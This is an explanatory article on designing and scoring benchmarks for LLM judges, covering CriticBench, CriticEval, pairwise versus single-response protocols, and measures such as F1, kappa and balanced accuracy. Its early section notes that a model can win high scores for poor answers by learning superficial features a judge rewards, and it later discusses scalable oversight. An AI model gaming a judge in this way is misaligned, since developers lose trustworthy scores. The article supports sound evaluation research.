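# Designing benchmarks for language-model critique: scoring single responses, comparing pairs, and what each shows about a judge

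## What is a critique benchmark, and when is a judge reliable?

A critique benchmark tests how well a language model finds faults in answers written by language models. Its makers collect questions, have one or more models answer them, and use a trusted method to establish which answers are wrong, or which of two is better. They then show the questions and answers to the model being tested, called the judge, and check its opinions against these established results. Each answer the judge examines is called a response, and the checkable part of the judge's output ("incorrect", "6 out of 10", "the first is better") is called its verdict. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced CriticBench, an early benchmark of this kind, and defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries".

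Developers now use judge models for work that people used to do. According to *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these models score training data, determine whether a release goes ahead and rank successive saved versions of a model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model can get high scores for poor answers by learning superficial features that the judge rewards. A weak judge therefore harms both the leaderboard and the model trained on its scores.

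### One wrong answer and what a judge can do with it

Luo and colleagues give an example from their benchmark. Razors come four to a pack and cost $4 a pack. The shop has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and the customer has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost if she buys two packs? Google's PaLM 2 model added the price of both packs to get $8, subtracted the coupon to get $6, divided by eight razors and answered 75 cents. The arithmetic is correct, but the model ignored the free pack. The customer pays $4 less $2 for eight razors, so each costs 25 cents.

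A judge could return any of these:

| Output | On the 75-cent response | What a marker checks it against |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Incorrect | The known answer, 25 |
| Score | 3 out of 10 | A score from people |
| Preference | A second response, which reaches 25 cents, is better | A known better response |
| Written critique | The second pack is free, so she pays for one pack only | A person's reading, or a critique that people have already checked |
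| Corrected answer | 25 cents, with the working | The known answer, 25 |

In the printed example, PaLM 2 judged its own response and returned a sound critique with the label "incorrect".

These outputs carry very different amounts of information. A coin toss gets the label right half the time, but it can't identify the free pack. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) breaks a written critique into units, one per flaw. Each unit gives the flaw's location, a description, a suggested repair, the criterion it violates and its severity. In the razor example, the location is the step that multiplies two packs by $4, and the severity is high because the error changes the final answer.

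Judging a critique is a separate task from writing one. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each model jointly on several distinct tasks: saying whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique, saying whether a given critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer in response to the critique.

### Two protocols, and the parts of an item

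In the single-response protocol, which many papers call pointwise, the judge sees one response at a time and labels or scores it. In the pairwise protocol, it sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. In the listwise protocol, it sees several responses at once. *RealMath-Eval*, a 2026 study of judges that grade mathematics, describes the usual division, with pairwise judging central to preference collection and single-response scoring used where a user needs an absolute judgment, as in grading a student.

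The razors example shows how the two protocols can give different information about the same responses. Suppose one response says 75 cents and another says 80, and both are wrong. A pairwise judge might have good grounds for preferring one, perhaps because its working contains fewer slips, but a customer who trusts that response still has the wrong price. A single-response judge that labels both "incorrect" is right both times, but its labels don't help someone who must pick the better attempt.

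A benchmark item has four parts: a prompt, one or more responses, an answer key and a marking rule. The answer key is the label, score or preference that the makers compare with the judge's verdict. In the razor example, a program compares 75 with 25 and sets the key to "incorrect". The judge earns its point if its final label matches the key, and its reasoning earns nothing directly.

The marking rule can greatly change a judge's score on the same items. Each item in Tang and colleagues' benchmark is a pair of conversations, and a generating model has planted one flaw in one turn of one of them. The key records the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and a judge gets credit only if it names all three. If judges had to name only the better conversation, guessing would earn half the points on average. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tighten the rule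 for pairs differently, showing each pair in both orders and giving credit only when the judge picks the right response both times.

### The basic measures

Take ten responses, of which four are faulty. A judge flags five as faulty, and three of those five really are.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. The judge flagged three faulty responses and passed four sound ones, so seven of its ten verdicts were correct, an accuracy of 70%.

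Precision is the share of its flags that were deserved: three of five, 60%.

Recall is the share of the faults that it found: three of four, 75%.

F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which here comes to 0.67. It stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that flags only one response, and does so correctly, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. Its F1 is 0.40, while a plain average would overstate its performance at 0.63.

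Accuracy on its own depends heavily on the mix of responses. A judge that passes everything scores 60% on this set and would score 90% on a set with one faulty response in ten, having found nothing in either. Cohen's kappa is a common correction. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out their labels at random in the same proportions, and divides by the most that could have remained:

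κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the judge that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.6, and kappa is 0. For the judge with 70% accuracy, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4.

Some published kappas should be checked against the agreement rates reported with them. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human preferences. The judge with the highest kappa matched people on 85% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51. The paper attributes the drop to chance agreement, which explains only part of it, since 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.77 at the paper's chance rate of about one third. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them, which would explain much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.51.

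The usual measure for scores is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). Say people give four responses 1, 3, 5 and 7. A judge that gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10 has a Spearman correlation of 1, though every score is three points too high. If it swaps the middle two and gives 4, 8, 6 and 10, the correlation falls to 0.8. So a high rank correlation is good evidence that a judge orders responses as people do, but it doesn't show where to put a pass mark.

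### Consistent and wrong

In ordinary speech a reliable judge is one that people can trust. Measurement theory uses the word more narrowly. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, set out the distinction: random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, is a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes them all the same way, is a problem of validity. For judges it is clearer to speak of consistency, meaning a judge's agreement with itself, and validity, meaning its agreement with the truth or with a key that one has reason to trust. Two lines are enough to separate them:

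- Answer key for the 75-cent response: incorrect.
- Judge's verdict on five runs: correct, correct, correct, correct, correct.

The judge agrees with itself every time and is wrong every time.

Repeating a prompt and swapping the two responses in a pairwise prompt test different kinds of consistency, and a judge can pass the first test while failing the second. A judge that always picked the first response would give the same answer on every repeat, but would change its winner on every pair when the order was reversed. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992, the highest they measured, but it picked the response in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed judge.

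A judge whose verdicts vary at random cannot be right every time, so it makes some sense to test for consistency first. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a judge with people only after the judge has passed consistency tests, one of which requires a reliability coefficient above 0.7.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a coefficient also depends on how varied the responses are. He tested a related statistic, KR-20, which reflects how far the lines of a checklist agree in separating good responses from bad. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, checked constructed science answers against ten-line checklists, its verdicts gave a KR-20 of 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the error-free key. In simulation, with the judge's error rate held at the measured 4.72%, changing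 the spread of quality among the responses moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The score of 0.52 therefore reflects the test set more than the judge.

Validity also has two parts, and researchers have tested one far more than the other. A judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the quality of a response unchanged, and it should change when an edit changes that quality. Rewording the razor response should not make the judge accept it, but correcting it to charge for one pack instead of two should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thermometer stuck on one reading would pass the first test perfectly. The study gave seven judges scientific claims with small edits, some harmless and some that made a claim go beyond its evidence. People decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict on about 94% of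 the harmless edits but changed it on only 32% of the edits that mattered. This is one fairly subtle criterion, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for arithmetic errors, but the result shows that a very stable judge can still miss most of the changes it is meant to catch.

### Good enough for what?

Even a judge with respectable validity may suit one job and not another, so it helps to start from the job. Adding more measures does not settle whether a judge is suitable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) combines accuracy, agreement, bias probes and error correlations, but still lists calibration and the quality of long written reasons among the things it leaves out.

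Someone who filters bad answers out of a data set needs to know which way the judge errs. In Zhu's experiment, the judge's overall error rate was 4.72%, but it accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Because almost all its mistakes were wrongly accepting missing points, a pass mark applied to its scores admits more answers than the same mark applied to the true scores.

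When a judge chooses the best of several answers, only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the response it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

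Much of the 0.47 correlation came from prompts on which all the responses were good or all were poor. After subtracting each prompt's average, the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores and gave many ties. Landesberg gives an example of four responses with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all and one is picked at random, the user gets about 0.74 on average instead of 0.90. The 21% figure depends on the accuracy of the reference scores, which came with the data.

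Landesberg allows that an overall measure can still be appropriate for ranking whole systems over many prompts. Errors that affect every system alike tend to average out, but a judge's preference for one system's style would not.

The written critique matters most when it is used as feedback, and its reader may be a person supervising a model whose work they cannot easily check. Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more of them when they had a model's critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They liken the comprehensiveness of a critique to recall, and they found that longer critiques covered more of the real bugs but also contained more invented ones, which could mislead a reviewer into a mistake. People working with the critic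 caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

Researchers call the wider aim scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. It remains largely a proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

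## How were the first critique benchmarks built and scored?

Three early critique benchmarks have been called CriticBench. Luo and colleagues used the name in 2023 for the benchmark that contains the razors question. Lin, Gou and colleagues used it in *CRITICBENCH* (2024) for a separate benchmark with different questions and a different marking rule. The third is an early version of Lan and colleagues' CriticEval, titled *CRITICBENCH: Evaluating Large Language Models as Critic* (2024), which has the same nine tasks and four kinds of judgment as the later version. A "CriticBench score" in a later paper could therefore come from any of the three, and scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

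### Collecting the responses

A critique benchmark needs wrong answers, and they can't all be glaring, because strong and weak judges would both catch them. Luo and colleagues put most of their effort into this problem. They also wanted a method that needed no human labour, so they chose questions whose answers a program can check:

- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words, including the razors question;
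- HumanEval, 164 Python programming tasks with tests that run the code;
- TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, here in multiple-choice form.

Five sizes of PaLM 2 answered the questions, and a version with extra training on code also answered the programming tasks. Each model answered every arithmetic and TruthfulQA question 64 times and every programming task 100 times. Removing empty and other invalid outputs left 780,000 responses. All of them came from a single model family because the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta would have complicated an open release.

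They then kept one correct and one incorrect response per question and model, which left 15,000. They drew the incorrect one from the responses that gave the model's most common wrong answer, on the theory that the most common mistake is also the most convincing. For example, if a model answered a question 100 times and gave the right answer 50 times, wrong answer y 40 times and wrong answer z 10 times, they drew only from the 40 responses ending in y. This doesn't work for code, since two programs with the same bug can look quite different, so there they drew from the failing programs that passed the most tests. Those programs tend to work in general but break on some corner case.

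They also favoured longer responses. For arithmetic, their sampling formula made a response about 65% more likely to be picked than one a sentence shorter. Earlier research had found that responses with more reasoning steps are more often right, so a long correct response is less likely to be a lucky guess. A long incorrect one should be harder to fault.

Finally, the makers dropped the responses of the two smallest models and filtered the questions by difficulty. Their measure, the correctness rate, compares two counts from the repeated answers:

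correctness rate = times the model gave the right answer / times it gave its most common wrong answer

In the example above, the rate is 50/40, or 1.25. A very high rate means the question is too easy, while a rate near zero means it is too hard or the official answer is wrong. The makers kept rates between about 0.35 and 1.41 for arithmetic and between 0.35 and 2.83 for TruthfulQA, partly because those limits left about 1,000 items in each set. For programming, they used the ratio of passing to failing programs. Because HumanEval is small, they removed only the tasks with a ratio above 1 and kept all the hard ones, so this part is probably the most difficult. The finished set has 3,234 items: 1,136 in arithmetic, 1,082 in programming and 1,016 from TruthfulQA. Exactly half the responses in each part are correct.

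The razors question had a correctness rate of 0.93, well within the stated limits. But the appendix also gives one example from each part of the finished benchmark, with rates of 2.97 for arithmetic, 1.08 for programming and 16 for TruthfulQA. All three exceed the limits, so either the examples or the limits are wrong.

This way of selecting items also makes their difficulty depend on PaLM 2. On most of them, PaLM 2 was about as likely to give one particular wrong answer as the right one. The set is probably especially hard when PaLM 2 is the judge, since it can make the same mistake again. A judge from another model family, which tends to make different errors, might easily reject some of these wrong answers.

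Lin and colleagues aimed for breadth instead. They took questions from 15 existing datasets in five domains:

| Domain | Items | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,304 | School and competition problems |
| Commonsense | 1,129 | Questions that need everyday or general knowledge |
| Symbolic reasoning | 646 | Working out a date from a description |
| Coding | 464 | Writing a short Python function |
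| Algorithmic tasks | 282 | Counting the objects in a list |

Eight models wrote the responses: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. The makers removed responses that contained no valid reasoning and sampled the rest at random. They did not select for convincing mistakes, so the 3,825 items include any obvious ones that were sampled. About 52% of the responses are wrong.

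Lan and colleagues wanted CriticEval to include responses with a range of quality, because a translation or chat answer is seldom simply right or wrong. They collected around 100 prompts for each of nine tasks: translation, summarising, question answering, general chat, handling harmful requests, mathematics solved in words, mathematics solved with a program, code shown with its execution results, and code shown without them. For mathematics and code, they kept only questions that some models with 70 billion parameters had failed.

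Models of various sizes answered the prompts, GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 7, and people corrected the ratings. The makers then chose a low-, a medium- and a high-quality response to each prompt. "High" is relative, since one high-quality chat response is rated 5 and contains factual errors. For eight of the nine tasks, the makers also added a "correct" response. In mathematics and code, GPT-4 wrote it with the official solution as a hint. For the other tasks, GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answer over several rounds, and the makers kept the last version. The ninth task, code with execution results, has no "correct" response because the results would have shown that it was right.

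### Establishing which responses are wrong

As in the razors example, Luo and colleagues used a program to set their whole answer key. It compares option numbers for TruthfulQA and runs the tests for code. This takes little work and is easy to repeat, but the key depends only on the final answer. If a response reached 25 cents per razor through two mistakes that cancelled out, the program would mark it correct, and a judge that spotted the mistakes would lose the point.

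Lin and colleagues used a similar check, then had GPT-4 assess each response too. When the two disagreed, human reviewers decided. In one example they printed, a programming task asks for the words in a sentence that have a prime number of letters. The response compares each word's length with the list 2, 3, 5, 7. It passes every test, but the reviewers labelled it wrong because it would miss an eleven-letter word. In another case, the matching rule rejected "Polk County" because the official answer was "polk", and the reviewers accepted it. They also found a date question about a fifth wedding anniversary that had no correct option.

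The earlier benchmark has at least one item of the first kind. The programming task in its appendix is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The response also wrongly returns "true" when the gap equals the threshold, but it passed the tests and is labeled "correct" in the key.

Adding GPT-4 to the process has its own drawbacks. The manual review focused on cases where the matching rule and GPT-4 disagreed, so an error they shared could easily remain. GPT-4 also wrote some of the responses and was one of the judges being tested.

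Translation and chat have no official answer to match, so CriticEval depends much more on people. Lan and colleagues had three to five annotators work on each score, and the average correlation between annotators was 0.79. For the pairwise part, they made an easy pair (low against high quality) and a hard pair (medium against high) for each prompt. GPT-4 generated an initial preference for each pair, and people revised it.

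The benchmark also needs reference critiques, which a grader uses as model answers when marking a judge's written critique. GPT-4 drafted these too, with access to the official answers for mathematics and code, and people revised them. The makers did not have people write the critiques from scratch because annotators who tried this in a trial overlooked some obvious or severe faults, and because it would have cost about $28,900 at the $8 per critique that an earlier project had paid. People revised 25% of GPT-4's critiques of single responses, 35% of its comparisons and 48% of its corrected answers. The makers concede that in open-ended tasks such as chat, the drafts inevitably influenced the people revising them.

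### What the judge does and how it earns points

In the 2023 benchmark, the judge sees a question, a response and a few worked examples of marking. For arithmetic, it is prompted to act as a school teacher who does not have the correct answer. The judge writes an analysis before labelling the response correct or incorrect, and Luo and colleagues report the accuracy of these labels, averaged over eight runs. When the output has no label, which is rare, the program records "correct", so a judge that never followed the format would score 50%, the same as guessing.

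They defend ignoring the analysis by citing research in which models with better reasoning steps also reached better final answers. This is reasonable for averages over many items, but it doesn't show that any single analysis is sound.

Lin and colleagues use the same kind of label but report F1 on the wrong responses, mainly to allow for unequal numbers of right and wrong ones. A judge that flags half the responses at random has a precision of 51.6% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 50.8. F1 can also reward a judge for flagging too much. The judge then receives the question, the response and its own critique, and writes a corrected answer. Lin and colleagues score these answers by accuracy. Since 48.4% of the original responses are right, a judge that changed nothing would score 48.4%, and one that spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones would score lower.

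CriticEval has four kinds of task, which its makers call dimensions. Most of them have one part that a program marks and another that GPT-4 grades:

| What the judge does | Part that a program marks | Part that GPT-4 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on one response | Score from 1 to 7, by Spearman correlation with people's scores | Written critique |
| Comparison of two responses | Preference, by both-order scoring | Written comparison |
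| Correction | New answer in mathematics and code, by pass rate | New answer in the other five tasks |
| Feedback on feedback | Score for a critique, by Spearman correlation with people's scores | None |

For the last row, four models wrote critiques, and three people scored each critique from 1 to 7. The judge has access to the reference critique when it scores these critiques.

Both-order scoring is strict because a judge must be right in both orders, so one that chose at random would get credit for only a quarter of the pairs. The prompt also allows a judge to answer that neither response is significantly better, but that answer earns no credit.

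The printed prompts request the judge's score or preference separately from its critique. So a judge could give a response a low score and then praise it in the critique, and neither the mark for the score nor the mark for the critique would show the contradiction.

GPT-4 grades a written critique by comparing it with the reference critique, which has a fixed score of 8 out of 10. It explains the comparison and gives a score from 1 to 10, with scores above 8 for critiques it finds better than the reference. In one published example, a user asked for cool music from the 1920s, and the response suggested "In the Mood" and "King of the Jazz Band". The reference critique says that Glenn Miller recorded "In the Mood" in 1939 and that the other title is not a recognisable song. The critique from Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat accepted both titles and only asked for more background and examples. GPT-4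 gave this critique a 2. Lan and colleagues also checked that GPT-4's grades are closer to people's when it is given the references.

They report two overall scores. For the graded text, they average feedback, comparison and correction. For the parts that a program marks, they average all four rows of the table, after converting the correlations from a scale of −1 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 100. This conversion makes the overall score hard to interpret. A judge whose scores were uncorrelated with people's would get 50 on each of the two correlation parts. If it also chose preferences at random (25) and made no successful corrections (0), its overall score would still be about 31. The conversion also halves the weight of any improvement in correlation. Raising one correlation from 0 to 0.4 adds 20 points to that part, the same gain as correcting 20 more answers in every 100.

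The size of CriticEval is uncertain. One table gives 3,608 items for written critiques and 2,892 for scores and preferences, or 6,500 in all, but the breakdown by task adds up to 5,972. That breakdown lists only 20 pairs per task for testing preferences, so each pair is worth five percentage points. A judge that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way, which is too wide to be of much use for assessing a single judge on a single task.

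The three designs compare as follows:

| | Luo and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Lan and colleagues (CriticEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Single-response | Single-response | Single-response and pairwise |
| Tasks | Arithmetic, Python, common misconceptions | 15 datasets in five reasoning domains | Nine tasks, five of them in language and chat |
| Items | 3,234 | 3,825 | 5,972 or 6,500 |
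| Responses | PaLM 2 only, chosen for convincing errors | Eight models, sampled at random | Many models, in four grades of quality |
| Answer key | Program | Program and GPT-4, with people settling disagreements | Mostly GPT-4 drafts that people revised |
| Marking | Accuracy | F1, then accuracy after correction | Spearman, both-order scoring, pass rate, GPT-4 grades |
| Not tested | Pairs, written critiques, corrections | Pairs, quality of written critiques | Written feedback on feedback, tool use, consistency across repeated runs |

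### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

The scores are out of date. GPT-4 was the best judge in both 2024 benchmarks, and many of the other judges were open models that few people still use. Some patterns in the results are more interesting than the rankings, but several of these depend on how the tests were designed.

Luo and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models did about as well as chance. The largest PaLM 2 was the only model without further tuning that did clearly better than chance on arithmetic and TruthfulQA, and even it reached only 54% on code. They concluded that critique ability emerges only in large models. Lin and colleagues put the threshold at about 13 billion parameters, but their own results don't fit this very well. With worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had an F1 of 55.7, above the 50.8 for guessing, while the 13-billion-parameter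 Llama 2 scored 32.5.

Models that answer questions well also tend to judge answers better. Microsoft's small Phi-2 was one exception, answering 45% of the questions in Lin and colleagues' benchmark correctly but scoring an F1 of only 26 as a judge. GPT-4 scored 86 and the next-best model 64. The average across 15 models was 50.7, slightly below what guessing would score. GPT-4 had helped to set the answer key, which may have raised its score somewhat, but probably not by the full 22 points of its lead, since people settled the disagreements.

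These scores also changed a great deal with the wording of the prompt. About 52% of the responses were wrong, but Vicuna 13B flagged 22% as wrong when asked only for a verdict and 4.8% when asked for an analysis too.

As PaLM 2 models got larger, they became better at judging their own arithmetic, but on TruthfulQA they stayed near chance at every size. Luo and colleagues suggest that rechecking can catch an arithmetic slip, but a model that has learned a misconception will apply it again when checking its answer. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

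They tested a practical use of self-critique. A model answers each question 64 times. When its answers are divided, it discards those it labels incorrect and takes the most common of the rest. On GSM8K, this raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 91.3% to 92.7% and GPT-4's from 95.8% to 96.2%, compared with taking the most common answer without the check. These small gains suggest that even a mediocre judge can be of some use when it only has to break a close vote.

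Correcting a response proved much harder than labelling it. Of the 15 general models that Lin and colleagues tested, 11 lowered the share of right answers when they corrected the responses, even with worked examples to follow. GPT-4 raised the share from 48% to 70%, but it got 74% when it answered the questions from scratch. Seeing a flawed response seems to have misled GPT-4 more than critiquing it helped.

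Lin and colleagues also compared which questions a model could answer, judge and correct. Many questions fell into the "judge only" group, and they concluded that models know a good deal that they don't express when they answer. But a judge choosing between two labels will often be right by luck, while lucky free-form answers are rare, so one would expect a large "judge only" group even if the models had no hidden knowledge.

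CriticEval offers better evidence on what a good critique is worth. Lan and colleagues had models correct responses with three kinds of help:

| Source of the critique | Mathematics and code, pass rate | Other tasks, GPT-4's grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference critique | 43.7% | 7.12 |
| The model's own critique | 13.0% | 5.48 |
| No critique | 14.4% | 5.16 |

In mathematics and code, the models' own critiques did not improve the pass rate, while the reference critiques tripled it. The comparison probably overstates the value of the reference critiques, because GPT-4 had the official answers when it drafted them. The annotators removed direct mentions of those answers, but a precise account of an error can still give most of the solution away. A judge without the answers could not be expected to do as well.

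The written critiques of single responses most often failed by missing an error or by giving a poor suggestion for repair, or none. GPT-4 did best, with an average grade of 7.81 for its written critiques, close to the 8 assigned to the references. But GPT-4 was also the grader, and it had drafted the references itself. Annotators had left most of its single-response drafts unrevised. Its near tie with the references is therefore weak evidence that it could criticise as well as a careful person.

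## What does scoring one response at a time show about a judge?

A judge that sees a single response has to decide whether it is good enough, which pairwise tests don't require. A judge that would score two responses 3 and 5 out of 10 should prefer the second, and so should a judge that would score them 7 and 9. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the preference, so no number of preferences can show which responses a judge would consider acceptable. Allowing ties doesn't help much, because a tie could mean that both responses are excellent or that both are useless.

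### When every response is bad

The line between right and wrong responses matters most when all the available responses are wrong, as when four models all overlook the free pack in the razors question. A single-response judge can reject all four, but this is difficult. A judge that catches 80% of wrong responses would reject all four only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power) if its misses were independent. They probably aren't, since a judge that overlooks the free pack in one response is likely to overlook it in the next. This would raise the 41%, but it also means that a judge that fails on a question will tend to accept several of the wrong answers.

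A test that scores single responses needs sound responses as well as wrong ones, because a judge that rejected everything would get full marks if all the responses were wrong. The share of sound responses that a judge flags as wrong is its false-alarm rate. Pairwise tests have no equivalent measure, because a judge that prefers one of two sound responses isn't calling the other wrong.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the models under review improve. Suppose a judge flags 80% of faulty responses and 10% of sound ones. If half of the responses are faulty, 89% of its flags are correct. If only one in twenty is faulty, that falls to 30%, although the judge is as good as before.

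A judge's scores can be consistently too generous or too harsh. In CriticEval, people often gave low-quality responses scores near 1, the bottom of the scale, and Lan and colleagues report that models tended to score them higher. The models' rank correlation with people was also slightly lower on low-quality responses (21.9, where 100 is perfect) than on medium-quality ones (23.1). Lan and colleagues attribute this to leniency, but that doesn't really explain it, because a rank correlation ignores a uniform shift in scores. A more likely reason is that people's scores hardly differ when most of them are close to 1, which leaves little order for a judge to reproduce. Detecting leniency requires comparing the average scores directly, or setting a pass mark and counting the mistakes on each side of it.

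### Ability and readiness to say "wrong"

A judge's labels depend on how well it can tell right from wrong and on how readily it labels a response wrong. We can think of the judge as scoring each response by how likely it is to be wrong, then flagging every response above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more faults and raises more false alarms, but doesn't change how well the judge can tell right from wrong.

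F1, the measure in Lin and colleagues' *CRITICBENCH*, mixes the two. The published results use 50.8, the F1 for flagging half the responses at random, as the baseline for guessing. But 51.63% of the responses are wrong, so a judge that answers "wrong" every time has a recall of 100% and a precision of 51.63%:

F1 = 2 × 0.5163 × 1 / (0.5163 + 1) = 0.681

This judge needs no ability, yet its score of 68.1 beats nearly everything in the table of results. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored higher, and GPT-3.5 did so with just one of its three prompts. Llama 2 70B Chat's best score was 67.64. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for critique, scored 65.29. Lin and colleagues took this as proof that such training works, since GPT-3.5 scored only 51.44 when asked for an analysis and a verdict.

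They may be right about Auto-J, but its F1 can't settle the matter. At least three very different judges would get the same score on this benchmark:

| Judge | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 89% of responses at random | 89% | 89% | 65.3 |
| Makes both kinds of mistake | 65% | 37% | 65.3 |
| Never raises a false alarm | 48% | 0% | 65.3 |

The first judge is useless. The third would help someone discard bad training data without losing any good data.

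F1 can also make a judge look worse than guessing when it has some ability. Vicuna 13B, which flagged 22.04% of the responses with one prompt and 4.8% with the other, had F1 scores of 40.99 and 11.84, both far below the 50.8 for guessing. If these scores pool all the items, one can work backwards from them to the error rates:

| Prompt | Faulty responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | F1 | F1 for random flagging at the same rate |
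|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29% | 14% | 41.0 | 30.9 |
| Analysis and verdict | 6% | 3% | 11.8 | 8.8 |

With both prompts, Vicuna flagged faulty responses about twice as often as sound ones, and around 69% of its flags were correct. So its ability to tell them apart was weak but fairly stable, and F1 collapsed mostly because the model flagged fewer responses with the second prompt. It's hard to say why. Both prompts told the judge to find problems with "your previous answer", but the second also asked for the output in JSON, a structured data format, so the analysis may not have been the cause.

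The same flaw affects comparisons between subjects. In *CRITICBENCH*, about 66% of the mathematics responses are wrong, compared with 34% in the algorithmic tasks, such as counting objects. A judge that always answered "wrong" would have an F1 of 79.9 in mathematics and 50.8 in the algorithmic tasks, and one that flagged half the responses at random would have 57.1 and 40.5. The models' average F1 fell from 48.3 in mathematics to 26.8 in the algorithmic tasks. Much of that drop may come from the different shares of wrong responses rather than from algorithmic responses being harder to judge.

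### Better measures than F1

The simplest remedy is to report both error rates. If a single number is necessary, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the share of faulty responses that the judge flags and the share of sound responses that it passes. A judge that flags responses at random scores 50% on balanced accuracy, however often it flags, and so does one that always answers "wrong". The three judges with an F1 of 65.3 would score 50%, 64% and 74%.

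Changing the mix of responses doesn't change balanced accuracy as long as the two error rates stay fixed. Other measures are less stable. Consider a judge that is right about 80% of the faulty responses and 80% of the sound ones:

| Share of responses that are faulty | F1 | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.35 | 80% |

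Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, have a particular job in mind, which is using a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a model's true rate of bad responses is x. The judge will report a rate of

y = (share of bad responses flagged) × x + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − x)

The gap between two models' reported rates is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which is the share of bad responses the judge flags minus the share of sound ones it flags. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled, (J + 1) / 2. For example, a judge that flags 76% of bad responses and 15% of sound ones has a J of 0.61. If two models misbehave 10% and 20% of the time, the reported rates would be about 21% and 27%. Both figures are much too high and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6, but the models are in the right order.

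That judge comes from a real comparison of two judges on a set in which 8.3% of responses broke safety rules. The other judge flagged 57% of the bad responses and 8% of the sound ones, for a J of 0.49. It scored slightly higher than the first judge on F1 (0.47 against 0.45) and higher on plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but lower on balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). Collot and colleagues call the first judge the correct choice.

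Their argument leaves out sampling noise, though. A larger gap between two models helps only if it stands out from chance variation, and false alarms add to that variation. In this example, the two effects nearly cancel, so the judges would need about the same number of responses to detect a given difference. In a second example from Meta, the wrong judge arguably gets the higher balanced accuracy. One judge flags 25% of bad responses and 2.5% of sound ones, while the other flags 20% of bad responses and no sound ones. The first scores about a point higher. But where about 20% of responses are bad, a standard sample-size calculation shows that the first judge would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference between models.

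The paper also reports a simulation that does include sampling noise. Over 100,000 rounds, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, and choosing by F1 did so 62% of the time. However, the simulated judges had random error rates, so about half were worse than a coin toss. F1 is especially poor at ruling out such judges, so its disadvantage is probably smaller among real judges.

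Balanced accuracy still depends on the cut-off, and a judge that flags almost nothing will score close to 50% whatever its ability. By the estimates above, Vicuna's balanced accuracy fell from 57% to 52% between the two prompts. If the judge gives scores or probabilities instead of labels alone, the area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty response gets a worse score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Because it doesn't depend on a cut-off, it measures the judge's ability separately from its readiness to flag responses. Anyone who plans to use the judge's labels still needs the two error rates at the cut-off the judge applies.

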